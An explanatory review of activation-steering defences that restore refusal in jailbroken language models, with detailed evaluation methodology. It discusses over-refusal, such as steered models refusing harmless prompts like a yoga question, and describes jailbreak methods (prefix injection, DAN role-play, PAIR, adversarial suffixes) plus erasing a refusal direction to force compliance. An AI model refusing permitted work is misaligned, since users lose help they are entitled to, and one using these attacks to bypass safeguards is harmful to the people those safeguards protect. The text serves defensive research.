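# Restoring refusal against jailbreaks: on every prompt, or only when a detector flags one

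## What it means to restore refusal

Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt written so that a model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or a role, and others append a near-gibberish string that a search program found to work. Refusal restoration is any intervention at run time that makes the model refuse such requests again. The defences discussed here mostly do this by changing the model's internal state while it reads the prompt and writes its reply, and they leave its weights unchanged.

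A safety-trained model refuses to write a phishing email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords. An attacker then asks for the same email as a prop in a novel, tells the model to begin with "Sure, here it is", and gets the email. Another user asks how to kill a Python process. This question is harmless, but its wording resembles a threat, and it would also resemble the attack if the user pasted it into the same novel-writing template. An ideal defence doesn't need to change the response to the plain phishing request, because the model already refuses it. It restores the refusal for the novel version and leaves the answer to the Python question unchanged, with or without the template.

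### The refusal direction

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, called activations. Each layer in turn computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so each prompt corresponds to a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and we can check whether the prompts the model refuses lie apart from the ones it answers.

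Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that they do. For each of 13 open chat models they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the user's text, where the model is about to begin its reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

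This gives one candidate for every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another set of prompts and kept the one that best removed refusals when erased and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports that in Gemma and Llama models, harmful prompts align with such a direction far more than harmless ones do, and that the alignment grows layer by layer up to the layer the direction comes from.

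Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations during generation:

h′ = h + αr

In this formula, h is the activation before the push, h′ is the activation after it, and α (alpha) is the steering strength. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond a Single Direction* that a positive α moves the model towards the harmful average and so towards refusal, while a negative α moves it towards compliance. Arditi and colleagues added r at its full length, which is α = 1. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) first rescale r to length one, so their α is a distance and cannot be compared with an α from a paper that skips that step.

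A made-up model that represents each prompt as two numbers illustrates the arithmetic. Two harmful requests land at (3, 5) and (5, 5), with average (4, 5). Two harmless ones land at (0, 1) and (2, 1), with average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is r = (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing r by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score, which measures how far it lies along the arrow, is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. In this example, the model refuses whenever the score is above 4, and steering uses α = 0.3 on every prompt.

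| Prompt | Position | Score before | Score after | Reply after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, asked plainly | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 8.5 | refusal, as before |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 4.1 | refusal restored |
| Ordinary harmless request | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 3.5 | answer, as before |
| Harmless request that sounds alarming | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.3 | refusal, wrongly |

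No other value of α fixes the last row. Steering adds the same amount, 5α, to every score, and the alarming-sounding question had a higher score than the jailbreak before steering, so any push large enough to make the model refuse the jailbreak also makes it refuse the question. A detector could use the first coordinate to decide when to steer, because that coordinate is at least 3 for every harmful prompt in the example and at most 2 for every harmless one. Real models have thousands of coordinates and no sharp threshold, and too large a push breaks their output into repetitive text.

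The push works in real models as the formula predicts. Arditi and colleagues added r while models answered 100 harmless instructions that they normally follow, and the models refused them. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model gave a reason that fits the request, not just a stock phrase, which is consistent with the paper's caution that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. Erasing the direction at every layer made the models comply with harmful requests, nearly all of which they had previously refused. Together, the two experiments show that the direction controls refusal and does not merely accompany it. The yoga reply also shows a drawback of using the push as a defence, because it works just as well on harmless prompts.

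### What a jailbreak does to the signal

Restoring refusal makes sense only if jailbreaks remove something that a push can put back. The first direct evidence came from the same paper. Arditi and colleagues found one adversarial suffix, a machine-optimised string, that worked against the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions in three versions: plain, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The model's activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction on the plain and random-suffix versions, but with the adversarial suffix the alignment fell to about the level seen on harmless instructions. The adversarial suffix also shifted attention from the harmful instruction to itself in the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to the refusal direction, which partly explains the drop.

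That result covers only one suffix and one model, as the paper acknowledges. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a similar marked fall in alignment under adversarial prompts. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran a finer-grained test in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Yeo and colleagues identified a small set of features that drive refusal and another set that represents kinds of harm. They then took harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, had GPT-4o remove the disguise, and compared the two versions of each request, keeping only cases where the model refused the undisguised one.

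Successful disguises reduced the activation of the refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama, while failed ones reduced it by 18% and 10%. The comparison with failed attacks makes this evidence persuasive because a disguise changes many things about a prompt, and most of them may be unrelated to the outcome. Under successful attacks, the harm features lost 49% of their activation in Gemma but only 10% in Llama, so Llama still represented most of the harm in requests that it went on to answer.

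*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found the same separation using directions instead of features. Many jailbreaks lower the refusal signal, and in some of these cases the model still internally represents the request as harmful. Some persuasion attacks, which use arguments to get the model to help, change that representation. *HARC* (2026) compares how three well-known attacks affect the two signals while the model processes the prompt. DAN, a role-play in which the model can "do anything now", suppresses refusal but leaves harmfulness intact. CodeAttack suppresses both. PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the request until the target complies, drives the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal is active.

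The PAIR result seems to conflict with *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026), which used the same attack on three instruction-tuned models and found that safety features became less active. The largest drop was 80%, from 59.6 to 11.9, in a feature of Qwen3-1.7B. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. *HARC* projects the whole activation onto an averaged direction, while Swain and Dutta follow single features chosen because refusals depend on them. Even among those features, a minority became more active under attack (four of the ten listed for Qwen3-8B). "Jailbreaks suppress refusal" therefore describes many attacks fairly well, but not all. The exceptions matter most for a defence that acts only when a detector flags a prompt, because an attack that makes the request register as harmless removes the signal a harm detector looks for.

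### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated than the single direction in the 2024 paper's title. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for regions in which every direction controls refusal, and found cones of up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but several pairs were close to 0.

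In the same paper, steering along each of the various directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. That would explain why defences built on a single averaged direction work at all. It also suggests that choosing a better direction will not by itself keep a defence from refusing harmless prompts.

Swain and Dutta tested an intervention much narrower than a direction. On jailbroken prompts, they restored a single safety feature to the level it had when the model refused. This rarely brought the refusal back, although switching off one such feature on a refused prompt could make the model comply in as many as 82.5% of trials. Refusal in their models seems to depend on several features at once, and an averaged direction can shift many features together.

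Models that write out their reasoning before they answer add another complication. Yang and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful instructions that it normally refuses. With its original reasoning text held fixed, the steered model complied in 39% of cases. Deleting the reasoning raised this to 70%, and letting the model write new reasoning under steering raised it to 94%. When they stopped steering but kept the new reasoning, the model still complied in 48% of cases. Part of the refusal was evidently in the written reasoning, which steering can change only if the model writes it again. The experiment covers one model and removes refusal instead of restoring it, so it is only indirect evidence about defence. It suggests that a defender of a reasoning model should steer from the start of the reasoning, before the model has written reasoning that favours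 complying.

### A model with little refusal to restore

Steering amplifies behaviour that a model has already learned in training. This limited what Bosco and Srinivasan could do with Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model with light safety training that seldom refuses harmful requests. Its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and a detector built on them flagged every jailbroken harmful prompt in the test. Yet no steering strength produced refusals. Weak steering left the output unchanged, and stronger steering turned it into broken text before any refusal appeared. They tried two ways of choosing the layers and got the same result with both.

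So a model can represent harm clearly without tending to refuse harmful requests. A fixed refusal, a stock message that the system returns whenever the detector flags a prompt, would still work for such a model because it doesn't depend on the model's training. Steering works only if the model already refuses harmful requests when they are undisguised.

### Refusing everything

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer when a jailbreak is used, usually as judged by another model. A system that refuses every prompt has a rate of zero, so this measure alone is not enough to tell a good defence from a useless assistant. Developers of defences now commonly report it together with the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. *TERM* (2026), for instance, plots the average share of attacks that each method stops against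 the share of harmless prompts it refuses.

Bosco and Srinivasan's results for Falcon-Mamba-7B show that the problem occurs in practice. This model has a refusal direction even though it carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Under an attack that dictates the opening words of the reply, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 98.0% of harmful prompts. Steering on every prompt cut that to 5.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 12.0% to 86.0%. Steering only when a detector flagged the prompt also cut attack success to 5.0% and left over-refusal at 12.0%, though the harmless prompts were of the kind the detector had trained on, which gave it an advantage. On Zamba2-7B, which combines a running state with attention, steering on every prompt made the model refuse 99.0% of the harmless prompts.

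Unconditional restoration applies the push toward refusal to every prompt, so the push has to be gentle or precise enough that the model still answers harmless requests. Gated restoration applies it only to prompts that a detector flags, so it depends on which jailbreaks the detector catches and which harmless prompts it flags by mistake. Graded restoration varies the strength of the push continuously with the prompt instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

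## How attack success and over-refusal are measured

Written as fractions, the two rates introduced above are:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ attacked harmful prompts

over-refusal rate = refusals ÷ harmless prompts

When a detector can stop a prompt before the model answers, an attack must get past both the detector and the model. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the defence lets the prompt through and a judge finds the answer harmful. For over-refusal, *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) counts a harmless prompt as refused if either the defence rejects it or the model declines to answer.

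A detector's flag rate is not an over-refusal rate. In one test by Bosco and Srinivasan, Falcon-Mamba-7B without any defence refused 32.5% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, and the detector flagged 21%. Returning a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt gave an over-refusal rate of 47.5%. This is less than the sum of the two rates, 53.5%, because the model already refused some of the flagged prompts.

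### Base rates and intervals

Attack success with a defence should be compared with the base rate, which is the rate without it. In the same study, the gate cut attack success from 98.0% to 5.0% on Falcon-Mamba and from 25.0% to 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, so it prevented far more successful attacks on Falcon-Mamba, even though Llama ended with the lower rate. Over-refusal needs the same comparison. RWKV-6, a recurrent model, refused 32.0% of harmless prompts both with and without the gate, so the gate did not raise its over-refusal rate. The base rate should also come from the same run as the defended rate, because it can vary between runs. Undefended Zamba2-7B refused 11.0% of harmless prompts in one run and 3.0% in another.

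Each rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so it needs an interval. The usual choice is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Bosco and Srinivasan use the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p on n prompts, with z = 1.96 for 95%, it is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

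Their headline result is 10 harmful answers to 200 attacked prompts, so p = 0.05:

centre = (0.05 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.0585

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.0002375 + 0.0000240) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.0311

The Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. It extends further above 5% than below it, as it should, since a rate can't fall below zero. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.0% to 8.0% here, but it fails when no attack succeeds because it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 100 reaches 3.7%.

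Bootstrapping, which recalculates the rate on many random resamples of the same results, has the same weakness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports 0.0% attack success, with an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%, for a Gemma model tested on 420 prompts. All 420 attacks failed, so no resample can contain a success. A Wilson interval for the same result would reach 0.9%.

Small samples can leave even a large effect in doubt. On RWKV-6, the gate cut attack success from 47.5% to 27.5%, but with only 40 prompts the intervals (32.9% to 62.5% and 16.1% to 42.8%) overlap. Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for a judge's mistakes or an attack that nobody tried.

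### Keyword matching and judge models

Keyword matching scores replies with the least compute. A program looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a successful attack. The alternative is a judge model, usually a language model trained for content moderation, which labels the reply safe or unsafe based on both the request and the reply. Bosco and Srinivasan mainly use Llama Guard 3, and Hazimeh and colleagues use WildGuard.

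Keyword matching works badly on replies that open with a disclaimer and then comply, and steering produces many of these. In one attack on Falcon-Mamba, the prompt told the model to play a character who would answer anything. With the gate on, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, against 13 without it. A keyword check that counted those openings as refusals would put attack success at 15.5%, whereas Llama Guard, which classifies the whole reply, put it at 30.0%. Some replies began "I am not promoting illegal activities" and continued "however, here is a step-by-step guide". Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that steering produces the refusing opening, while the role-play text still in the context leads the model back to the harmful answer.

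Judge models make mistakes too. One of their experiments on RWKV-6 shows errors by both methods. They removed the refusal direction from the model's activations while it answered plain harmful prompts, and as a control they removed a random direction instead. They then scored the replies in three ways:

| Scorer | Harmful answers, refusal direction removed | Harmful answers, random direction removed |
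|---|---|---|
| Keyword check on the first 200 characters | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Two human raters, on a small sample | 60.7% (n = 28) | 5.9% (n = 17) |

The keyword check missed about half the harmful answers in the middle column because many replies began with an apology and then helped. But in the control column, its figure was much closer to the human raters' than Llama Guard's was. The human figure rests on only 17 replies, but its Wilson interval ends at 27.0%, still below Llama Guard's 32.3%.

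The human ratings come from a larger check of the judge. Two people independently labelled 300 replies, seeing only the request and the reply and not which model or defence had produced it. They agreed with each other on 89.0% of the replies. Llama Guard's stored verdicts covered 97 of the replies on which both raters agreed, and it matched them on 92, or 94.8%. The corresponding kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.90:

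kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If about half the replies are harmful, two scorers guessing at random would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, the 94.8% agreement is therefore (0.948 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or roughly 0.90. In all five errors, Llama Guard labelled a reply harmful that both people labelled safe. These errors make the defence look slightly worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better.

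This is a better check than most automatic scores get, but it has two limits. Bosco and Srinivasan left out the 34 of 300 replies that the raters couldn't agree on, which were probably also the hardest for a judge. All 97 replies also came from Falcon-Mamba, and the RWKV-6 control suggests that the same judge may be less accurate on another model.

Judges also differ in how readily they call a reply harmful. For undefended Falcon-Mamba, Llama Guard gave an attack success rate of 98.0%, while ShieldGemma, a stricter judge from another model family, gave 78.0%. For machine-optimised suffixes on Mistral-7B, the rates were 41.0% and 16.0%. Drops measured by the same judge can be compared, but rates from papers that used different judges can't be compared directly.

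Measurements of over-refusal have the same problem, but it gets less attention. Nguyen and colleagues use Llama Guard for attack success but string matching for over-refusal. String matching can miss a refusal that politely changes the subject, because it contains no stock phrase, and can count a helpful answer that begins with "I'm sorry to hear that" as a refusal. In Bosco and Srinivasan's results, undefended Falcon-Mamba refuses 12.0% of alarming-sounding prompts in the main comparison but 2.0% in a side comparison that uses a keyword check. The choice of scorer may explain part of this odd gap.

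### Broken text

The broken text that too strong a push produces contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword check counts it as a successful attack on a harmful prompt and as a proper answer to a harmless one. The effect can be large. In the following test on Falcon-Mamba, the push went to one component of each steered layer's output on every prompt, and its strength is a multiple of that component's typical size:

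| Strength of the push | Attack success | Over-refusal | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0% | 13.3% | not given |
| 1 | 77.5% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 43.3% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |

When the push is doubled from 2 to 4, the model mostly stops producing usable text. Judged by the two rates alone, however, an effective but overcautious defence appears to become one that stops no attacks and refuses nothing.

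A judge model doesn't solve this, because it can label broken text as harmful or harmless. On Mistral-7B at a steering strength of α = 4, Llama Guard scored 87.0% of replies as harmful, although only 40.0% were coherent. At least 47 of those 87 percentage points therefore came from broken text, which made the defence look useless. On Llama-3.1-8B at the same setting, Llama Guard scored no replies as harmful, which made the defence look perfect even though 37.0% of replies were broken.

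A coherence screen catches much of this by measuring repetition. Bosco and Srinivasan use two. The single-token screen marks a reply as broken if one token makes up more than 40% of it, or if the number of different tokens is less than 30% of the total. The word-pair screen accepts a reply only if at least half of its pairs of neighbouring words are different from one another and no word makes up more than 30% of the text. The two screens agreed on 88.1% of 750 saved replies. The word-pair screen catches repeated phrases, such as "the product is that the product is", which the single-token screen can miss. But it also rejects anything shorter than four words, so it would count a refusal such as "I can't" as broken. Neither screen catches fluent nonsense, because both measure only repetition.

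Researchers then have to decide how to count broken replies. Suppose 200 attacked prompts produce 20 harmful answers, 80 refusals and 100 broken replies. Attack success is 10% if broken replies count as failed attacks, 20% if they are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. Hazimeh and colleagues leave out invalid replies and replies that the judge couldn't classify, and they note that the sample size may therefore vary between defences. Reporting the share of broken replies next to each rate avoids this choice. The share matters for harmless prompts too, because a broken answer to a harmless question doesn't count as over-refusal. Steering every prompt at α = 4 left only 53.3% of harmless answers coherent on Llama-3.1-8B and 20.0% on Mistral-7B.

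### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Few defences refuse obviously harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, so tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that defences are likely to refuse. The four sets of prompts that recur in this literature were built in quite different ways.

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2024), is a small, handwritten set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts cover ten ways in which a safe request can look unsafe, with 25 prompts for each. These include words with two meanings ("How can I kill a Python process?"), figures of speech and questions about historical crimes. The unsafe prompts are counterparts to the safe ones, such as the same question about a person. They are used to check whether a model that answers the safe prompts can tell the two kinds apart or just answers everything.

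OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2025), uses language models instead of hand-checking so that it can include more prompts. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as requests that sound harmful but aren't, and a panel of other models filtered out any that still seemed unsafe, leaving about 80,000 prompts. A typical one might ask which household chemicals people should never mix. The hard subset consists of about 1,000 prompts that several strong models refused, so baseline refusal rates on it are high. Under the same keyword check, undefended Falcon-Mamba refused 32.5% of the hard subset, compared with 2.0% of XSTest's safe prompts. Some of the hard prompts are also borderline enough that a refusal is arguably right.

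JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues (2024), pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For instance, it pairs a request for a defamatory article about a US president with a request for a factual one. This tests whether a defence reacts to the topic of a request rather than its intention. With only 100 harmless requests, a defence that refuses none of them could still have a true over-refusal rate of up to 3.7%.

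WildJailbreak (Jiang et al., 2024) is the only one of the four whose harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations, then had language models apply combinations of them to both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless prompts written this way, called adversarial-benign, number roughly 79,000 for training and 210 for evaluation. Such a prompt might ask the model to play a retired detective dictating his memoirs and explain, in character, how a city archive stores old case files.

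None of these sets is a sample of what people actually ask, so an over-refusal rate of 12% on XSTest doesn't mean that 12% of users get refused.

### Wrapped benign prompts

A wrapped benign prompt is a harmless request placed inside a jailbreak template, usually the same template used for the harmful requests in the attack test. An example is a request for the health benefits of yoga, placed in a template with the instruction to begin with "Sure, here it is". The template makes this prompt resemble an attack, whereas an alarming-sounding prompt such as "How can I kill a Python process?" resembles one because of its wording.

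| | Asked plainly | Inside a jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | A refusal means the push is too strong, or the detector flags almost anything | A refusal means the defence reacts to the template |
| Alarming wording | A refusal means the defence reacts to certain words | A refusal could come from the words, the template or both |

The distinction matters because researchers usually put the harmful test prompts inside a template and ask the harmless ones plainly. A detector can then get a perfect result by recognising the template, without detecting harm. On Zamba2-7B, for example, a detector flagged none of the harmless prompts when they were asked plainly and all of the harmless prompts that were wrapped in the template. XSTest prompts would not reveal this problem, however many were used, and wrapped questions about yoga would not reveal that a defence refuses any mention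 of killing.

WildJailbreak's adversarial-benign prompts cover more attack styles than a single template does, but a fixed template allows a cleaner comparison because only the request inside it changes. The undefended model's refusal rate also needs to be measured separately on wrapped prompts, because a template that tells the model to open its reply agreeably may well make it refuse less often than usual.

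In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) start from 400 prompts known to have drawn a harmful answer from a particular model. For each one, another language model writes 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reuse the original's most harmful words. A good repair makes the model refuse the original and the harmful variants without affecting its responses to the ten harmless prompts. The preservation score averages all ten, so by itself it can't show whether a defence reacted to structure or to vocabulary.

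Refusing harmless prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template matters more for some templates than for others. Few people paste a harmless question into "do anything now", but many ask for help with fiction, and a defence that treats every fictional frame as an attack would refuse their harmless requests.

### What ordinary benchmarks miss

General tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, are a poor measure of over-refusal because their questions rarely resemble attacks. Papers still often cite unchanged scores on them as evidence that a defence is harmless. In Canesse and colleagues' experiments with four steering methods, MMLU scores could stay nearly the same while the patched models refused many harmless prompts close to the attack. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge this limit in their own results. Falcon-Mamba's MMLU accuracy was 0.478 with and without the gate because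 the detector flagged none of the questions and steering was never applied, so the unchanged score is not evidence that steering leaves the model's abilities intact.

Hazimeh and colleagues measured the gap on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of its reply in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Two of the defences they tested change only the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave safely, and RPO appends a suffix optimised to resist attacks. On science questions, mathematics and programming tasks, the model refused on average 0.93% of prompts with Self-Reminder and 0.19% with RPO. On XSTest, its refusal rate rose from 12.22% to 20.56% with Self-Reminder and to 28.33% with RPO.

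These figures come from 180 XSTest prompts. The Wilson intervals are 8.2% to 17.8% for the undefended model, 15.3% to 27.0% for Self-Reminder and 22.3% to 35.3% for RPO. RPO therefore clearly increases over-refusal, and Self-Reminder probably does too, though this is less certain. Tests on ordinary tasks sometimes detect part of the increase. RPO led Dream-7B, another diffusion model, to refuse 11.70% of programming tasks, but it doubled the model's refusal rate on XSTest, from 28.33% to 57.97%.

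### Answer length

Bosco and Srinivasan's main results, including the 5.0% for Falcon-Mamba, use replies cut off after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Many real answers are much longer, which gives a reply that opens with a refusal more room to turn into compliance. When they let the model write 256 tokens, attack success rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under prefix injection, which dictates the reply's opening words, and from 30.0% to 55.0% under role-play. The prefix-injection interval for the longer replies, 12.9% to 23.4%, is entirely above the one for the shorter replies.

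| Steering strength at 256 tokens | Attack success: prefix injection | Attack success: role-play | Coherent replies: prefix injection | Coherent replies: role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | 98.0% | 82.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 91.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 55.0% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The coherence results are more concerning than the attack success rates. At α = 4, the steering strength chosen at 64 tokens, only 10.5% of the replies to prefix injection were coherent, so most of the attacks counted as failures produced broken text rather than a refusal. Weaker steering kept the text intact but stopped no attacks, and no strength tested both defended the model and kept its replies coherent.

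The result covers one model, but the problem comes from the steering itself, so removing the detector wouldn't help. Unconditional restoration at the same strength would produce the same replies to these attacks. A fixed refusal avoids the problem because its text doesn't depend on steering and the detector scores the prompt only once, before the reply begins. Over-refusal stayed at the undefended rate at both lengths because the detector didn't trigger steering on the harmless prompts. The two headline rates at 64 tokens would not have shown any of this on their own.

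### The minimum for a fair report

An unconditional defence needs the undefended model as its comparison. A gated defence also needs the same push with the detector switched off, and a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the detector or the steering did the work. In each of these conditions, a fair report gives:

- attack success for each attack separately, since an average can hide a total failure (with Self-Reminder, LLaDA-8B's average over nine attacks was 28.41%, while one of them still succeeded 94.86% of the time);
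- refusals of ordinary, alarming-sounding and wrapped benign prompts, as three separate rates;
- the number of prompts and an interval for every rate;
- the share of coherent replies, on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, with the rule that decides it;
- results at the length of answer that users would actually get;
- the same judge throughout, checked by people on replies from each model that the report covers;
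- for a gated defence, the detector's flag rate on every set of prompts.

With 200 prompts in each of four sets (attacked, ordinary, alarming-sounding and wrapped), comparing all four conditions requires 3,200 replies per attack and model. Fewer are needed when several attacks share the same harmless prompts.

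## The case for restoring refusal on every prompt

With an always-on push, no attack can succeed merely because a detector failed to flag it. Suppose a detector flags a share c of attacked prompts, and attacks succeed at rate a₁ with the push and a₀ without it. If the missed attacks are otherwise typical, attack success behind the gate is:

c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀

An unconditional defence acts on every attack, so c is always 1. On Falcon-Mamba, attack success was 5.0% with the push and 98.0% without it, so a detector that missed one attack in ten would raise the rate to 14.3%. The missed attacks might also be the most dangerous ones, since some jailbreaks make a harmful request register as harmless.

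An always-on defence is also simpler to run. A detector needs training examples, a threshold and new tests whenever attackers change their methods. The push needs only a direction, which can be found from a few hundred prompts, and a strength, which an operator can change without retraining. The difficulty is finding a push small or narrow enough to leave most harmless requests unaffected.

### Jailbreak Antidote

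Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, tested a push of this kind on nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They start from a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts that contains no jailbreaks. At each chosen layer they record the activation h at the last token of every prompt and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the prompts differ most:

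C = average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

d = the direction of length one that makes dᵀCd largest

Here h̄ is the average activation, and dᵀCd is the variance of the prompts' scores along d. Unlike the difference of averages that Arditi and colleagues use, this calculation doesn't need a harmful or harmless label on every prompt. It finds the refusal direction only if the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is the largest source of variation, which is plausible when the mixture consists of two such different groups. The calculation also doesn't determine the sign of d, so the developer has to choose the sign that makes a positive push lead to refusal.

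Most entries of d turn out to be close to zero, and a few are large. Shen and colleagues keep the largest k% by absolute value and drop the rest with a mask m, a list of ones and zeros:

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means to multiply entry by entry. If d were (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, 0.1), keeping half of its entries would give (0.7, 0, −0.7, 0), which changes two coordinates instead of four and keeps 99% of the length. The main tests use k = 5%, so in Llama-3-8B the push changes about 205 of the 4,096 coordinates at each layer it acts on.

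In their comparisons, changing every coordinate sharply reduced the quality of ordinary answers, while changing only 0.5% of them did little for safety. Changing 1% to 5% gave the best balance, and choosing the largest entries nearly always worked better than choosing the same number at random. Masking also shortens the vector, so the same α moves the activations less, which may explain some of the benefit. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trade-off between safety and answer quality across a range of α was nearly identical at 5% and 100%, which fits that explanation.

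To measure safety, Shen and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench with ten attacks. Llama-3-70B rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. This standard is lenient, because a harmful answer rated 9 counts as a success for the defence. For harmless requests they used AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions for which a judge model compares the defended model's reply with the undefended model's. A win rate of 50% means the defence made no difference to quality. The table converts their defence success rates into attack success rates, averaged over the attacks.

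| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with the push | Win rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6% | 0.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 44.7% | 4.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 46.8% | 20.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.8% | 28.2% | 52.0% |

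The table leaves out the ninth model, Qwen-1.5-7B, because its published figures match those of Gemma-2-2B in all but one cell, probably due to a copying error.

These are good results for a defence that adds no tokens to the prompt and keeps response times on ordinary prompts within 4% of the undefended model's, but they vary a lot between models. Llama-3-8B ended with a lower attack success rate than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and the similar-sized Llama-3.1-8B still had more than half its original rate, although Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more.

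The evidence on harmless prompts is weaker because AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions rarely resemble attacks and Shen and colleagues didn't use the harmless half of JailbreakBench. In a separate check on AlpacaEval, they counted replies that open with phrases like "I cannot" and found both Llama-3 models refused more as α rose.

In one example, Shen and colleagues asked a model for an anonymous letter attacking a coworker's biracial marriage, an account of how people wrote such letters in the past (the jailbroken version), and a letter celebrating the marriage. With no push, the model refused the plain hateful request but answered the jailbroken one. At α = 0.28 it refused both and still wrote the friendly letter, but at α = 0.51 it refused the friendly letter as well. A setting that works for these three prompts may not work for others. The usable range also differs between models. Shen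 and colleagues searched up to α = 0.6 for Llama-3-8B and up to 16 for Gemma-2-9B, so the "one parameter" has to be tuned again for each model.

### Edits to attention outputs, and a test on jailbreak-like prompts

DeTAM, a 2025 method by Li, Jiang and Wei, also acts on every prompt. According to Bosco and Srinivasan, it edits the output of attention before a transformer layer adds it to the residual stream, instead of editing the stream itself. For comparison, they applied their own push at the corresponding place in Falcon-Mamba, without a detector. Besides its effect on dictated openings, the push cut attack success from 81.5% to 30.0% under role-play and from 87.0% to 16.5% under fictional framing. In the same run, the model refused 86.0% of alarming-sounding prompts. Falcon-Mamba has no attention and the push was not DeTAM's, so the 86.0% shows a risk of this kind of edit but doesn't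 measure DeTAM.

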